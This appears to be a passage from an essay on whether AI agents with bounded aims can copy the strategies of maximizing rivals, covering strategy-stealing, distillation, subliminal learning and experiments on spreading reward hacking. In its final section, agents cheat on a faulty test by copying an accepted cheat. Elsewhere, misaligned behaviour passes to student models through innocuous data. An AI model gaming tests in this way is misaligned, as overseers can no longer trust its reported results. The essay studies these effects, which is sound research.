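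### Whether a method brings its aim along

An output is easy to copy because it is just a number, but an agent's methods may be harder to separate from its aims. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes an assumption under which they can be separated. It holds that for any strategy an AI with goals unlike ours could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that gains them about as much influence.

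The name comes from a proof about certain board games. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, so the second player can't have one. Similarly, if an AI with a strange goal built factories and saved the profits, an AI working for people could build similar factories and save the profits for them. Christiano calls what both AIs gain "flexible influence" because its owner can decide later how to use it.

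If rivals can copy the winning design, that helps AIs with different aims compete, but it doesn't directly help AIs with limited aims. An AI that copies a strategy for gaining as much influence as possible is also trying to gain as much influence as possible, but for someone else. A freight agent that books one shipment and stops has not copied that strategy.

In the comments on Christiano's post, the computer engineer Wei Dai raised the related objection that an AI that respects its user's current wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, so it may lose to one that plans far ahead. People may also be unable to understand a complex strategy well enough to copy it.

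Christiano replied that the user's wishes could be as broad as making money and staying in control of it, and need not be as specific as starting a car company. Dai answered that Christiano's earlier writings had described much narrower wishes, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday. He suspected that Christiano had narrow wishes in mind when arguing that an AI was safe, and broad ones when arguing that it could compete. Christiano said he meant what users would want on reflection, and that the AI would learn from a still smarter one that knew which resources were worth having.

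Dai's objection remains important for designs with bounded aims, even if Christiano's reply is right. An AI told to make money and keep its user in control may compete well, but its aim is hardly bounded. The reply doesn't show that an AI with a bounded aim, such as the narrow instruction about Tuesday, could keep up.

Christiano also said the assumption could fail even if people knew how to copy every strategy, since some might not try, or might hand their resources to a badly designed AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. A market equivalent would be a company that sees a better method but keeps its old one.

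### What a bounded freight agent can copy

Many methods involve no aim. If a rival's freight agent is better at predicting which carriers will be cheap, a bounded agent can use the same predictions to choose its ten carriers.

It is harder when the rival wins by searching more, but even then a limit may cost very little. Suppose carriers' quotes for a shipment are spread evenly between $1,000 and $2,000, and each request costs 50 cents in computing. The lowest of n quotes averages 1,000 + 1,000/(n + 1) dollars, which gives:

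| Carriers contacted | Average lowest quote | Cost of requests | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | $1,091 | $5 | $1,096 |
| 44 | $1,022 | $22 | $1,044 |
| 50 | $1,020 | $25 | $1,045 |
| 200 | $1,005 | $100 | $1,105 |

A maximizer that accounts for the cost of requests contacts 44 carriers and beats an agent with a limit of ten by about $52 a shipment. But if the bounded agent's owner notices how many carriers the rival contacts and raises the limit to 50, the gap shrinks to less than 50 cents, so the agent copies nearly all of the advantage while keeping a limit.

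Copying works here because extra searching has diminishing returns, and because the useful part of the maximizer's behaviour can be reduced to a number that others can observe. A rival that wins by finding new kinds of business is harder to copy. The owner can add each new activity to the bounded agent's instructions after the rival has shown that it is profitable, but the bounded agent always starts later than the rival, and every addition loosens its limit a little.

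The longer the bounded design takes to copy improvements, the faster it loses share. Suppose each quarterly release brings an improvement that raises growth by 1 percent, and the bounded design gets each one a release later. It then always grows about 1 percent more slowly per cycle. If it starts with half of all instances, its share falls to a tenth in 55 years. If copying takes four releases, the same fall takes about 14 years.

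### Open weights and fine-tuning

The delay for AI models as a whole is now about one release cycle. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a closed model had first matched the scores of the best open-weight models on a general index. By that measure, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on December 3, 2026, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

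These delays depend on when they are measured, because they grow by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights in November. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the usual gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Raschka compares only models that the public can use, so the delay behind the laboratories' best internal models may be longer.

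When rivals trail by three months in ability, a developer who attaches a limit to a new ability has little time before others offer it without the limit. The short delay doesn't mean that rivals copy a closed design within three months, because they can reach the same score by their own methods, and the score doesn't measure aims.

Once a developer releases a model's weights, though, a rival can copy the model exactly and fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of examples. Developers produced the model families on Hugging Face this way. Fine-tuning lets a rival keep the model's general ability while trying to change a tendency the rival doesn't want, so even the first copy can have the same method as the original but a different aim.

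### Distillation and the dispute over it

A closed model is available only through its developer's service, but rivals can still train their own models on its answers. In this practice, called distillation, a "teacher" model supplies training examples for a "student". A Reuters review, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), covered more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on distillation. In one 2024 project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

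In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies' advisory, alleges that the six Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens, often through middlemen who hid where the requests came from, and that distillation is the core of their strategy. According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which Kimi K3.1 Pro is based on.

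China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) quote a spokesperson who described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too. They also object that the advisory provided no evidence.

The advisory gives long lists of models and skills but little that an outsider could check, and at least one detail doesn't fit the timeline. It says DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out.

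Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. AsiaOne quotes an American official who says Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms and data. Distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, but it can transfer selected skills to a smaller, cheaper model.

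A rival chooses which skills to copy, so it can leave out behaviour it doesn't want. A company could collect a maximizing agent's answers about freight rates and discard every example in which the agent kept searching past ten carriers, but it would have to notice those examples first. NSA, CISA and FBI say that the Chinese companies also distilled "agentic functions", the skills a model uses to carry out tasks on its own. A model trained on records of an agent at work is likely to pick up the agent's persistence along with its skill.

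The agencies advise American developers to slightly alter their answers to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful as training data. This would deliberately make copying less accurate. It would mainly protect the developer's lead in ability, and it gives no assurance about the student model's aims.

### Traits that students pick up from unrelated data

Discarding the unwanted examples may not be enough. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered what they called subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

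1. The researchers tell the teacher that it loves cats, and have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything but numbers.
3. They fine-tune the student on the remaining numbers, without telling it anything about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in one smaller open model. It did not appear between models that began training from different random weights, which suggested that teacher and student had to share a starting point.

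Later studies agree that the effect is real but differ on how robust it is. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the weights and leaving the originals unchanged, but not when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the student's instructions. In one test, the student mentioned wolves in 50 percent of answers when it had the same instructions as during training, and in 13 percent when it had none. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the student learns to shift its internal activity by a fixed amount in the direction of the teacher's trait. That study also found the effect only with LoRA-like training.

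Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, got it without LoRA, by training all the weights of a small model. They also found that teacher and student need not share starting weights, training data, size or architecture. But the effect was far weaker between different models. They counted how often a student came to favour the teacher's animal more than every comparison student did, and how much its preference rose in those cases:

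| Teacher and student | Share of runs | Median rise, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same design, but different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

A preference for cats is very different from an unlimited aim. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied a closer case and found that a misaligned teacher can pass misaligned behaviour to a student through harmless-looking data. In those experiments, the teacher determined the direction of the student's change and the data determined its size. None of these studies tested whether a student picks up a tendency to keep seeking more.

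If such a tendency behaves like the traits tested in the subliminal learning experiments, it should pass most easily from a developer's model to another model with the same base, and only weakly to a rival's. Subliminal learning would then help a lineage keep its aims from one version to the next, whether or not those aims are bounded. A rival with its own base model would mostly get the skills it asked for. The bigger danger for that rival is copying the persistence visible in the examples, if it doesn't remove those examples.

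### Agents that copy a teammate's cheat

Behaviour can also spread between agents without any training. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once per round it took part in. Vaid preregistered each experiment, fixing its design and planned analysis before running it. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. They were instructed not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they could not complete.

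Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent when it contained only honest work. In the experiment that checked whether agents copied code, every agent that cheated wrote its own, so they were copying the idea rather than the code.

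Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled work of six neighbours. He planted honest agents and one agent that always cheated. Where the planted honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three more rounds. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

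The agents' weights and instructions did not change, and the instructions still contained the rule the agents were breaking. A company that counted how many instances of each design it was running would have seen no change. So a limit can stop working because agents copy a method that violates it, even though their design still contains the limit and no customer has favoured a design without it.

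The effect varied greatly between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. A company could therefore prevent this kind of spread by choosing a different design, if the difference also holds outside programming problems with one faulty test.

The habit also faded quickly. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that hadn't. But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Restarting the agents would therefore remove most of the habit. Vaid leaves open what happens if an accepted cheat gets into the next model's training data, where it could become part of the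 design.
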